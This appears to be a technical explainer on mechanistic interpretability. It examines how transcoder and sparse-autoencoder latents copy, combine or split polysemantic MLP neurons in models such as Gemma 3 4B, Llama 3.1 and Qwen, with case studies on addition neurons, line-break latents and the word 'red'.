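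One argument for treating the combination as the real unit is that later layers receive only the sum of the neurons' contributions, in which the +2 and −2 for B cancel out. On the other hand, the A latent doesn't show how the layer would respond to a change. If we removed neuron 1 while the other two kept firing, the output would be (2, −2, 0). We could predict this from the three neurons, but not from a latent that had simply learned to promote A.

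*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) extends the argument for combinations by proposing that a weight matrix implicitly factors into two others, $W \approx CD$. The matrix $D$ turns the activations of polysemantic neurons into approximations of a larger number of single-concept features, and $C$ compresses newly computed features back into neurons. The paper compares $D$ to a transcoder's encoder and $C$ to its decoder, except that both are already present in the model's weights. If this is right, recovering the combinations would reveal quantities that the model itself uses, but the supporting evidence comes from small networks.

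### Do real neurons combine like this?

In WikiLM, a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so a neuron rarely if ever fires alone. Geva, Schuster and colleagues compared each layer's top token with the top tokens of its individual neurons on 4,000 pieces of text. In every layer, the layer's top token differed from all of its neurons' top tokens at least 68% of the time. This is good evidence that the layer's output doesn't just reproduce the strongest neuron's ranking of tokens. It doesn't show that neurons cancel each other's unwanted tokens, because a token that ranks second for many neurons can rank first when their outputs are added.

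Geva and colleagues (2022) found more direct evidence that neurons in the same layer push the same token in opposite directions. They looked at cases where an MLP layer in a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, and recorded that token's score from each of the ten neurons with the largest contributions. The scores ranged from −4.9 to 8.5, with a mean of 1.3.

But the same experiment suggests that tokens lose first place mainly because a layer promotes other tokens more, rather than because it pushes them down. When a layer knocked a token out of first place, the ten largest contributions gave that token a mean score of only 0.1. In the constructed example, B and C lose this way when neurons 1 and 2 fire without neuron 3. Token A wins with +4, but B and C still gain 2 each over the rest of the vocabulary, so a faithful latent for this output would promote all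 three. If tokens lose this way more often than through cancellation, many faithful latents will still promote several tokens, although they will favor some tokens over others more strongly than the neurons do.

The closest real parallel to the example comes from Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They recorded neuron activations in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 as a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token of text, and approximated it as a product:

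$$A \approx Z\,Y, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons with fixed positive or negative weights, and $Y$ gives the strength of each group at each token. Each column keeps only its largest entries, so the groups are small. Like a latent of a sparse autoencoder on neuron activations, each group writes a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, so this is an output-side split whose parts are made of neurons by construction.

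Shafran and colleagues found that groups for related concepts overlap. The groups for the different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each also has its own neurons that promote or suppress finer distinctions. The core neurons probably don't distinguish one weekday from another, so the choice of day would come from the combination. Amplifying groups during text generation moved the text towards the intended concept more effectively than using sparse autoencoder latents. This shows that the combined vectors have roughly the right effect, at least when a researcher adds them. It is weaker evidence about how often the model relies on such combinations, particularly since each factorisation had only 100 to 400 groups per layer.

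Transcoders may find similar groups. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe latents for "red" whose decoder vectors are roughly combinations of four neurons' output vectors. Almost any decoder vector can be written as a combination of the layer's output vectors, because there are more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. A combination is therefore weak evidence of a group unless it involves few neurons and they fire together.

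They also trained a transcoder in which each latent has a "parent" neuron and can fire only when the parent is among the layer's most active neurons. Each parent has 16 latents, so the design splits neurons on the input side, but a latent's decoder vector can differ from its parent's output vector. About 63% of latent activations came from latents whose decoder vectors closely matched a neuron's output vector. The rest came from latents with other output directions, which can avoid error only if they also account for what other neurons contribute.

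Another of their experiments shows that an output direction can exist in a layer without belonging to any single neuron. They trained a narrower MLP layer to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. In the original layer, neuron 4300 fires on opening brackets and promotes them. The imitation has a neuron that fires on brackets before citations, but it pushes the wrong way along neuron 4300's output vector. Along that vector, the difference between tokens where neuron 4300 is highly active and all other tokens is −6.2 standard deviations for this neuron, but +1.8 for the whole imitation layer. Punctuation neurons make up the difference, including one for dashes that contributes +3.1. None of them copies neuron 4300, so checking neurons one at a time would miss the bracket function.

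The whole output of a layer seems harder to interpret than the output vectors of its individual neurons. When Geva and colleagues projected entire MLP outputs onto the vocabulary, annotators could assign only 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, compared with 36.7% for individual output vectors. In WikiLM the figures were 19.7% and 55.1%. (These figures exclude concepts consisting of punctuation and very common words.) The reason may be that several groups of neurons are active at once and their lists of promoted tokens overlap in the sum. The dictionary then has to find the right groups, because summing all the neurons' outputs doesn't separate them.

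### Cancellation between layers

Neurons in different layers can also cancel each other's effects on a token. Suppose neuron 1 from the example fires alone in layer 10, and a neuron in layer 14 then subtracts 2 from B. If we ignore anything else the layers in between do, the total change is (2, 0, 0), so the model promotes only A. But a transcoder for layer 10 learns to reproduce (2, 2, 0), and a transcoder for layer 14 learns to reproduce (0, −2, 0). Even if both are perfectly accurate, neither has a latent that promotes only A.

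A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 14 could find the total. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single latent for both layers, but that latent would have to predict from the residual stream at layer 10 whether the neuron in layer 14 will fire, which may depend on information that the attention layers in between bring in from other positions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionaries can resolve superposition within a layer. They are somewhat more optimistic about handling superposition across layers by grouping related neurons in a circuit into "supernodes". In the example, the neurons from layers 10 and 14 would form one supernode that promotes A, and both would keep their original output vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave testing this idea to future case studies.

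## How often does a transcoder latent copy a single neuron?

A transcoder latent can combine several neurons or copy just one. A copy of a multi-token neuron promotes the same tokens, so a transcoder made mostly of copies would do little to separate those tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In most of them, copies are a small part of the dictionary but produce around half of the activity in late layers.

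### Identifying a copy

To decide whether latent $j$ copies neuron $i$, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the latent's encoder with the neuron's effective encoders and its decoder with the neuron's output vector. The latent is neuron-aligned (they call it a "neuron feature") if, for the same neuron,

$$\big|\cos(e_j,\; w_i^{\text{up}} \pm w_i^{\text{gate}})\big| > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\cos(d_j,\; w_i)\big| > \tau,$$

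with the threshold $\tau$ set to 0.6 or 0.7.

Random vectors would not pass, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, the closest of 20,480 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.08. In most transcoders, the latents that score high on both measures also form a visibly separate cluster. But the edge of the cluster varies between 0.6 and 0.9 across transcoders, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

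A decoder vector with a similarity of 0.7 to the neuron's output vector could also promote other tokens, because only 49% of its squared length lies along that output vector. At a similarity of 0.9, the figure is 81%.

Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked when the latents fire. They sampled latents from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B whose decoder vectors closely matched a neuron (0.8 or above) but whose encoder vectors varied. For each, they calculated the AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a token where the latent fires than on one where it doesn't (0.5 is chance).

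| Encoder similarity | Latents | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.50 | 29 | 0.61 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 0.70–0.85 | 35 | 0.98 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 119 | 1.00 |

The jump suggests that 0.7 is a sensible threshold for encoders, at least in this model, and that 0.6 lets in some latents that don't follow their neuron. A matching decoder alone is not enough to show that a latent copies a neuron. The second group has only 15 latents, so it's hard to say exactly where the jump occurs.

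### How common are copies?

The answer depends heavily on whether it is given as a share of the dictionary or a share of activations. The share of the dictionary counts every latent, including those that never fire. The share of activations counts each time a latent fires, so latents that fire often have more weight. The table shows both for the Gemma Scope transcoders, which have about 262,000 latents per layer and an L0 between 41 and 47. The first two columns of percentages are for one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. Each of the last two is an average over half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

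| Gemma 3 model | Dictionary, one late layer (%) | Activations, one late layer (%) | Activations, first half (%) | Activations, second half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
| 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |

The two shares differ so much because neuron-aligned latents fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. Neither share measures how much of the layer's output the neuron-aligned latents reproduce, since a weak activation counts as much as a strong one.

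In the single late layer, copies account for a larger share of the activations in larger models. This trend mostly disappears with the stricter threshold and the average over many layers, so the claim that copies produce about half of the activations in late layers is safer than the claim that their share grows with model size.

The growth in neuron-aligned latents' share of the dictionary is more robust. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute it to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of neurons per layer only triples between the 1B and 27B models, while the share in the table grows sixfold. The 27B transcoder has about 97,000 neuron-aligned latents for 43,008 sign-split neurons, so it has more than two copies of each on average, compared with about one in the 4B transcoder.

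Results for the other model families are broadly similar. In the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 8B transcoders, copies produce 47% to 65% of activations two thirds of the way through the model. The increase from early to late layers is less consistent, and in Qwen 3 1.7B the share falls from 26% in the first half to 14% in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the Qwen transcoders weak. All 13 transcoders are for base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, and 11 of them are per-layer. In the two cross-layer transcoders, the latents that write mostly to later layers tend to be the least aligned with neurons.

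The number of copies may be low in early layers because neurons there are more polysemantic, which could make them less useful to copy. If so, transcoders mostly copy the neurons that least need splitting. But Shabalin and Piotrowski only suggest this explanation, and they also found that the number of copies in early layers depends on how the transcoder is initialised and trained.

Copies are also common among the latents that matter for particular predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through the latents that contributed to it. In the last third of the layers, at least 40% of the latents in the graphs were neuron-aligned for every transcoder they tested except one, which had about 38%. Keeping only the ten most influential latents per token, instead of a hundred, raised the share in Gemma 3 27B from 70% to 77%. If the neuron-aligned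 latents were frequent but unimportant, their share would have fallen.

### The effect of training and width

Shabalin and Piotrowski found far fewer copies in transcoders they trained themselves. The following results are for TopK transcoders with 64 active latents, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with a threshold of 0.7. In the last column, a neuron counts as matched if any latent's decoder vector matches the neuron's output vector, regardless of the latent's encoder vector.

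| Latents in dictionary | Neuron-aligned latents | Share of activations (%) | Neurons matched by a decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 8,100 | 25.0 | 78 |
| 65k | 10,200 | 20.2 | 87 |
| 128k | 11,800 | 16.3 | 90 |
| 256k | 14,200 | 19.6 | 93 |
| 1M | 11,500 | 12.8 | 93 |

The 63.8% for Gemma 3 4B in the previous table also comes from layer 22, so a transcoder of about the same width on the same layer of the same model has less than a third of that share. The lower threshold explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. With the threshold at 0.7, a JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with different code had a share of about 47%, and a TopK transcoder trained with that same code had 29%. Both the activation function and other details of training seem to matter, and they don't have a full explanation. "Over half of activations" is accurate for several widely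 used transcoders, but not for transcoders in general.

From the last column, they conclude that every neuron eventually gets a latent if the transcoder is wide enough. This is a bit too strong, because the share levels off at 93%, and quadrupling the width from 256k doesn't raise it. The column's criterion is also loose, since a latent with a matching decoder may not activate when the neuron does. The 14,200 fully aligned latents at 256k could cover at most 69% of the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons, even if each copied a different one.

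The number of copies falls as the number of latents increases from 256k to 1M. Shabalin and Piotrowski think that stronger competition to be among the 64 active latents makes latents more specialised and less like neurons. That would help with splitting neurons, although a latent can become less like its neuron without becoming easier to interpret.

Sparse autoencoders copy neurons too. In an SAE on the MLP output of layer 22, with 262,144 latents, 4.4% of latents had encoder and decoder vectors that both matched the same neuron's output vector, and those latents produced 19.2% of the activations. The threshold for a match was only 0.5, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for transcoders.

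### A narrower input with the same output

In the Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron has a median of 2 neuron-aligned latents and a mean of 2.5. Usually there is one latent for each sign, and occasionally there is a second copy. The transcoder therefore splits the neuron by sign, which is the only output-side split a single neuron allows, and for most neurons these latents don't divide it any further.

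In this transcoder, such latents fire about a third as often as their neurons (the median ratio is 0.34, counting a neuron as firing when it is among the 32 most active in the layer). This splits the neuron by input at most, because $d_j$ points nearly the same way as the neuron's output vector or its negative, so the latent promotes nearly the same tokens whenever it fires.

It is also unclear whether the missing two thirds of the firings belong to other meanings. If the neuron's count includes both signs, splitting by sign alone could reduce the ratio to about a half. The high AUC values don't resolve this either, because a neuron is weakly active or inactive on almost all tokens. If a neuron fires strongly on 0.3% of tokens and a latent fires on a random third of those, the AUC is still about 0.999. A high AUC therefore shows that the latent's firings occur where its neuron is strongly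 active, but not which of the neuron's contexts the latent has kept.

Neuron-aligned latents track their neurons mainly when the latents are strongly active. When such a latent is the most active latent at a token, its neuron has a median rank of 12 among the layer's 10,240 neurons. When the latent is only the 32nd most active, the neuron's median rank is about 250. Weakly active latents of this kind therefore often fire on tokens where the neuron isn't among the top 32.

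### Addition neurons

Addition provides a good test because the neurons responsible are already known. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, and found that it uses the same method for questions such as which month is six months after August. They first found a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that carries the sum, by searching for directions that change the model's answer predictably when swapped between prompts. If the columns of $R$ span this subspace, then

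$$\omega(w_i) = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} w_i \rVert}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

measures how much of a neuron's output vector lies in it. In layer 18, only 28 of the 14,336 neurons had a value above 0.4. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons favours many answers. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 5, for example, responds similarly to sums that differ by 5. Two of the neurons have period 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The model reaches one answer by adding up the groups' effects, so neurons with broad effects combine to produce a specific one.

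Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same test, $\omega > 0.4$, to the decoder vectors of three transcoders for this layer and selected 48, 50 and 87 latents. These latents had the same periods as the neurons, and most were neuron-aligned. In the transcoder with 87 selected latents, the activations of the closely aligned latents had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their neurons over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. This transcoder had copied the model's way of adding, including neurons that each support many answers, rather than replacing them with a latent for each sum.

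They tested whether the latents matter by subtracting each latent's contribution from the layer's real output. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the 28 neurons. They attribute the effect to the 63 latents whose decoders closely match a neuron, and suspect that the other 24 are artefacts of training, because removing those 24 alone had no noticeable effect. However, removing the 63 alone reduced accuracy only to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 as well reduced it by another 45 points, so they apparently do matter once the close copies are gone. The case is strong evidence that the transcoder copies the addition neurons, but weaker evidence that the close copies account for the whole effect.

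### Line-break latents

In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described latents in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular distances from the start of a line. Together, these latents help the model predict where a fixed-width line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and measuring how often each latent fired at each position.

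Of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven each track a single neuron that peaks at the same position, although one of the seven resembles its neuron only in when it fires, not in its weights. The eighth latent's firing pattern had a correlation above 0.7 with 462 neurons, but its encoder vector didn't match any of them, so it is worth checking the weights as well as the firing pattern.

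Seven out of eight overstates how common such copies are, because the eight were the clearest examples. Across all layers, 142 latents passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 of them (19%) had an encoder similarity above 0.6. The looser test probably includes many latents unrelated to counting characters, so the true share could be much higher than 19%.

### When copying fails

Copying also occurs with small models. An earlier experiment used sparse distillation, which means training a sparse network to imitate another network. The original was an MLP layer from a two-layer model of children's stories, and the imitation was a ReLU layer four times as wide, trained with an L1 penalty. About 29% of the imitation's units, or roughly one per neuron in the original, had decoder vectors very close to a neuron's output vector. The experimenter called these units "neuron simulators". They accounted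 for most of the reconstructed output but were hard to interpret, scoring 1.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.8 for the other units.

The simulators' encoder vectors had an average similarity of only 0.15 to those of their neurons, yet one simulator's activations had a correlation of 0.99 with its neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski's definition would almost certainly exclude this simulator, so the definition may miss some copies in models where encoders are hard to learn. Copying also isn't inevitable, since the simulators almost disappeared at the strongest penalty tried in a similar experiment on a four-layer story model.

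Shabalin and Piotrowski trained four imitations of layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B at different widths, without any sparsity, including the narrow one that had no copy of the bracket neuron. The widest, with 10,240 neurons, could have copied the original exactly, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match at a threshold of 0.7. With half as many neurons, 28.2% had a match, and with an eighth as many, only 0.9% did. The smallest imitation had an FVU of 0.152, so an imitation can reproduce most of the layer's output while copying almost none of its neurons. The copied neurons tended to be those with the largest average squared activation.

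Mixture-of-experts models allow a similar test with a real transcoder. In these models, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts with 512 neurons each, plus a shared expert of the same size that is always active, for a total of 131,584 neurons. A transcoder with 262,144 latents has almost enough to copy both halves of every neuron. If it did that, there would be little point in training it.

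In the transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on layer 26, with 32 active latents, only 15.8% of the latents were neuron-aligned, and they represented 25.6% of the neurons. Starting the encoders at the neurons' own directions raised the share of neurons represented to 44.0%. Neurons that fire often were more likely to have a copy, but the router in this kind of model leaves most experts out at any given token, which limits how often their neurons fire. Many of the missing neurons were therefore probably missing because they fired too rarely for the transcoder to learn them, not because it had found a better way to divide them.

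## Can transcoder latents separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron?

A latent that copies a neuron may fire in fewer contexts than the neuron does, but it still promotes the same tokens. So if transcoders separate a neuron's meanings at all, they must do so mostly through latents that combine several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied one such case closely, for the word "red" in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. One transcoder separated the meanings of a polysemantic neuron in that layer, but another transcoder for the same layer did not.

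### The "red" case

Given a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", the model predicted "red". Three neurons in layer 22 fired on the Russian word, but none is specific to "red". Neuron 7405 (activation 8.00) generally fires on colour words and on the word "color" itself. Neuron 5039 (5.31) fires on "red", "transparent", "display", "visible", "appearing" and "redirect", among others. Neuron 10102 (1.40) seems to respond to spelling or sound, since it fires on "red", "ted" and "teddy". Ablation experiments suggested that neurons 7405 and 5039 together push the model towards its answer.

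In the Gemma Scope transcoder, the relevant latents for this prompt were copies of these three neurons. The copy of neuron 5039 fires on both "red" and "transparent", like the neuron itself. When strongly active, some of the copies respond to "red" more consistently than their neurons do, so this transcoder slightly narrows the range of inputs but doesn't separate the neurons' meanings.

Shabalin and Piotrowski got a different result with a TopK transcoder they trained themselves, which has 64 active latents. Two of its latents, 28197 and 29081, have their strongest activations all on "red". Neuron 5039 is the neuron closest to each of their encoder vectors, but neither latent is a copy of it. A third latent that fires on "red" is a copy of neuron 10102.

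To see how this transcoder divides the contexts of neuron 5039, they took the 4,096 contexts where the neuron fires most strongly and marked which of four related latents was most active in each. Two were the "red" latents. A third mostly covered fairness and transparency in the sense of openness, and the fourth covered appearance, visibility and optical transparency. This is a good split by most standards, since it even separates two senses of "transparency".

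It is unclear why one transcoder splits the neuron and the other doesn't. They differ in activation function, training code and where they attach to the model. The Gemma Scope transcoder also devotes more of its activity to copies, so its failure to split neuron 5039 is consistent with its general behaviour. One prompt isn't enough to tell how often either outcome occurs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary.

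### What the "red" latents promote

The evidence so far concerns what the neuron and the latents fire on. What the latents promote depends on their decoder vectors.

Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated each decoder vector as a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, using a greedy method that adds one neuron at a time:

$$d_{28197} \approx 0.68\,w_{5039} + 0.38\,w_{7405} + 0.15\,w_{10100} + 0.09\,w_{4137},$$

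$$d_{29081} \approx 0.49\,w_{5039} + 0.40\,w_{7405} + 0.21\,w_{10102} + 0.18\,w_{10100}.$$

The remaining two neurons respond to spelling. Neuron 10100 fires on "rid", "rig" and "rip", and neuron 4137 fires on the letter R. The squared cosine similarity is the share of a decoder vector's squared length that the approximation accounts for.

| Latent | Cosine, neuron 5039 alone | Share of squared length (%) | Cosine, four neurons | Share of squared length (%) |
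|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28197 | 0.73 | 53 | 0.85 | 72 |
| 29081 | 0.58 | 34 | 0.78 | 61 |

The three extra neurons add 19 percentage points for latent 28197 and 27 for latent 29081. If the output vectors were random directions, choosing three neurons greedily would add only about one point, so the combinations are probably not due to chance. The chosen neurons all relate to colours or to words that look like "red", which also supports this. Still, more than a quarter of one decoder vector and more than a third of the other lie outside these combinations, and nobody has explained what those parts do.

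Latent 28197 shares much of neuron 5039's effect on tokens, because 53% of the latent's squared length lies along the neuron's output vector. Suppose, for illustration, that neuron 5039 promotes "red" and "transparent" with a score of 1 each, that neuron 7405 promotes only "red", also with a score of 1, and that the rest of the decoder vector affects neither word. The latent's scores are then $0.68 + 0.38 = 1.06$ for "red" and $0.68$ for "transparent". Unlike neuron 5039, the latent favours "red", but it still promotes "transparent" 64% as much.

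All the weights in both combinations are positive, so neither latent subtracts neuron 5039's output vector. The other neurons or the unexplained remainder would have to suppress "transparent" to remove it completely. So in "red", the transcoder seems to separate the neuron's inputs well but its outputs only partially.

### Finding the clusters without a transcoder

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) separates the contexts that activate a neuron in GPT-2 small using only the neuron's own weights, without a trained dictionary. A neuron computes its activation by multiplying each entry of its input $h$ by the matching entry of its input vector $w$ and adding up the products. Foote kept the products separate, as a vector $h \odot w$, and grouped contexts where these vectors were similar, so that contexts in the same group activate the neuron through similar entries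 of $h$.

This separated the contexts of one layer-7 neuron into six groups, each with a recognisable theme. Another neuron had a common function and a rare one, and the common function appeared in almost fifty times as many contexts. A reader who saw only a few top examples would have concluded that this neuron had a single meaning.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a more systematic comparison on 50 randomly chosen neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, they collected up to 4,096 contexts in which it activated strongly and grouped them in two ways. In the first, they took the transcoder latents whose encoder vectors were closer to that neuron than to any other, and assigned each context to the most active of those latents. The second, a baseline, used k-means, which sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups (here 16) by their distance from each group's average. Each context's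 vector contained the activations of all neurons in the layer except the one under test and the eight that fire most often.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then assigned a new context to one of two clusters after seeing ten contexts from each. Random guessing would be right half the time. A harder version tested whether a few other neurons identify a cluster by replacing each cluster's contexts with contexts from the four neurons closest to it.

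| Clustering method | Cluster matching (%) | Matching by other neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK transcoder, 32 active latents | 93.7 | 73.1 |
| K-means | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemma Scope, L0 of 47 | 87.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemma Scope, L0 of 154 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

K-means did about as well as the best transcoder on both tests, so we can find a neuron's meanings from which other neurons fire with it, without a dictionary of 262,144 latents. Unlike k-means, a transcoder also provides output vectors that add up to approximate the layer's output. But these tests give no evidence that a transcoder finds better categories.

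A score of 93% doesn't mean that every cluster has a single precise meaning, because two random clusters from a neuron like 5039 might be "red" and "display", which are easy to tell apart. The Gemma Scope scores, however, may be too low for technical reasons. Its encoder vectors were too weakly aligned with neurons to produce usable clusters, so Shabalin and Piotrowski matched its latents by decoder vector instead. They also had to leave out more neurons because there were too few clusters to test.

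K-means did best when the model had to rely on the other neurons, which surprised Shabalin and Piotrowski. This seems less surprising given that k-means built its clusters from those neurons' activations, and its lead over the TopK transcoder is about the size of the error bars. More usefully, every method beat 50%. A few accompanying neurons are often enough to tell which meaning of a polysemantic neuron is present, as the colour neuron is for "red".

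### Tying latents to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski name three conditions that a group of latents would meet if it cleanly divided one neuron's contexts. Absorption means that each latent fires only when the neuron fires, coverage means that the latents together account for all of the neuron's firings, and exclusivity means that only one of the latents fires at a time. The term "absorption" already had a different meaning in research on sparse autoencoders.

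They tested absorption by counting a neuron as active when it was among the 128 most active in the layer. In the TopK transcoder with 32 active latents, a latent's closest neuron was active in 64% of the latent's firings. The figure was 63% for Gemma Scope and would be about 1% by chance. The link between latents and neurons is strong, but in over a third of firings the closest neuron is not among the 128 most active, so these latents are not strictly subdivisions of a neuron.

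Shabalin and Piotrowski judge informally that coverage is hard to achieve, because some of a neuron's firings have no clear theme and latents don't fire on some of the contexts in their cluster. The two "red" latents violate exclusivity, since they fire together on the same word.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried to enforce cleaner divisions during training. The transcoder with parent neurons, which they call a Neuron Feature Transcoder (NFT), guarantees absorption by design. A parent counts as active when it is among the top 64 neurons. At most four of a parent's latents can compete for the 32 places in the final selection, so exclusivity is not guaranteed. Each latent's encoder also includes a learned multiple of its parent's encoder.

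Their other method leaves latents free to fire but changes what they can look like. It adds a sparse neuron reconstruction loss (SNRL) that rewards encoder and decoder vectors for resembling combinations of a few neurons. At every training step, it finds the four neurons $S_j$ that are most similar to latent $j$, counting both encoder and decoder similarity. It then builds a weighted sum of those neurons' vectors, using the similarities as weights. For the decoder side, this gives

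$$c_j^{\text{dec}} = \cos\Big(d_j,\; \sum_{i \in S_j} \cos(d_j, w_i)\, w_i\Big).$$

The encoder score $c_j^{\text{enc}}$ is computed the same way, with the neurons' effective encoders in place of $w_i$. Training adds $-0.05\sum_j (c_j^{\text{enc}} + c_j^{\text{dec}})$ to the loss, which lowers the loss when four neurons are nearly enough to describe each latent. The latents' encoders are initialized to neurons' own directions. This initialization changes the result by itself, so the table includes a transcoder with the same initialization but without the extra loss term.

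| Transcoder | FVU | Closest neuron active (%) | Any of next three active (%) | Cluster matching (%) | Matching by other neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.195 | 64 | 77 | 93.7 | 73.1 |
| Started at neurons | 0.209 | 66 | 70 | 91.8 | 62.9 |
| NFT | 0.221 | 100 | 66 | 91.8 | 59.8 |
| SNRL | 0.213 | 71 | 57 | 92.7 | 65.7 |

NFT raises FVU by 0.026 and SNRL by 0.018, about 13% and 9% of the standard transcoder's error. NFT does worse despite having 25% more latents. Most of SNRL's increase seems to come from the starting point rather than from the extra loss.

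These drawbacks are modest, and with NFT a transcoder can reconstruct the layer fairly well even though every latent has to belong to an active neuron. But neither method made the clusters easier to tell apart. SNRL also largely failed to produce latents that combine several neurons, as it was meant to. It raised the share of latents aligned with a single neuron from about 30% (with the same starting point) to 67%, and the next three neurons were active less often than before. One likely reason is that an encoder identical to one neuron's already gets nearly the maximum reward, so the reward does little to move encoders that start there towards a combination.

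### Strong and weak activations

How much a transcoder can add depends on how mixed the neurons' meanings are, which varies with activation strength. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this mixing with a sort test, again in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They gave a language model ten contexts for each of two units and used it to classify which unit a further context came from. The units were either two sign-split neurons or two latents.

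When the ten contexts were the ones with the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as latents. When the contexts came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. This suggests that one meaning often dominates a neuron's strongest firings while the others appear lower down. (Bricken and colleagues had given the same warning about judging neurons by their top examples.)

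The neurons may not be as clean as latents, even at the top. The sort test measures whether two units differ. If the examples for neuron 5039 include both "red" and "transparent", the model can correctly assign another "transparent" to it even if the neuron has no single meaning. The test could therefore miss some polysemantic neurons.

The comparison over the whole range may also favour latents because neuron-aligned latents fire less often than their neurons. A latent's weakest recorded firings may correspond to fairly strong firings of its neuron, so some of the latents' advantage could come from leaving out weak activations rather than from separating meanings.

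### Pairs of words

Latents have their clearest advantage over neurons in detecting bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words such as "social security" and "public health". Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the single best neuron in Gemma 3 4B with the single best latent on each of 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or a programming language. The neuron did better on 70 tasks, the latent did better on 18, and they tied on 25. Across several models, the tasks where latents won were consistently those that involved detecting bigrams.

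They therefore tested 1,500 bigrams from web text, searching the first six layers for neurons and latents that could distinguish each bigram from contexts containing only one of its words. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, while the best single latent averaged 0.96 to 0.99. With eight neurons, the average rose to at least 0.98.

They also checked whether the selected unit specialised in the bigram by looking at the context in which it fired most strongly. This context contained the target bigram in 75.6% of cases for latents in the Gemma Scope transcoder and 0.0% of cases for neurons.

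This fits the idea that neurons represent some concepts in combination. A handful of neurons can together identify "social security" even though none of them is specific to it, and a single latent can represent the combination. A polysemantic neuron that responded to ten bigrams could pass the specialisation check for at most one of them, but that doesn't explain why the neurons almost never passed.

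The advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with a Matryoshka objective, which requires smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the layer on their own, passed the check for 21.7% of bigrams. A standard TopK transcoder passed for only 2.6%, although it classified contexts about as well. A model with enough neurons may also separate some meanings without a transcoder. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in the routed experts passed for 20.1% of bigrams, far more than in the dense models.

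Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these bigrams as separate features. The test shows that latents detect particular word pairs, but not which tokens those latents promote. It also concerns early layers, where the list of promoted tokens is least informative.

### Earlier evidence on promoted tokens

The best direct evidence that latents can have cleaner promoted tokens than neurons comes from older work on sparse autoencoders. In a one-layer model, no later layers come between a unit and the prediction, so the unit's token scores are close to its actual effect. Bricken and colleagues found a latent in such a model that fires mainly on Arabic script. This script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the latent was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. The tokens the latent promoted most were Arabic characters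 and pieces of characters, and their scores formed a separate group well above the rest of the vocabulary.

The neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent's fired on a mixture of non-English languages. The tokens it promoted most included many in Russian and Korean, and its scores for Arabic tokens were only slightly positive on average. The latent combined many neurons, 27 of which had weights of at least 0.1, and its three largest weights were negative. This is much closer than anything in the "red" case to the cancellation that a clean output-side split requires.

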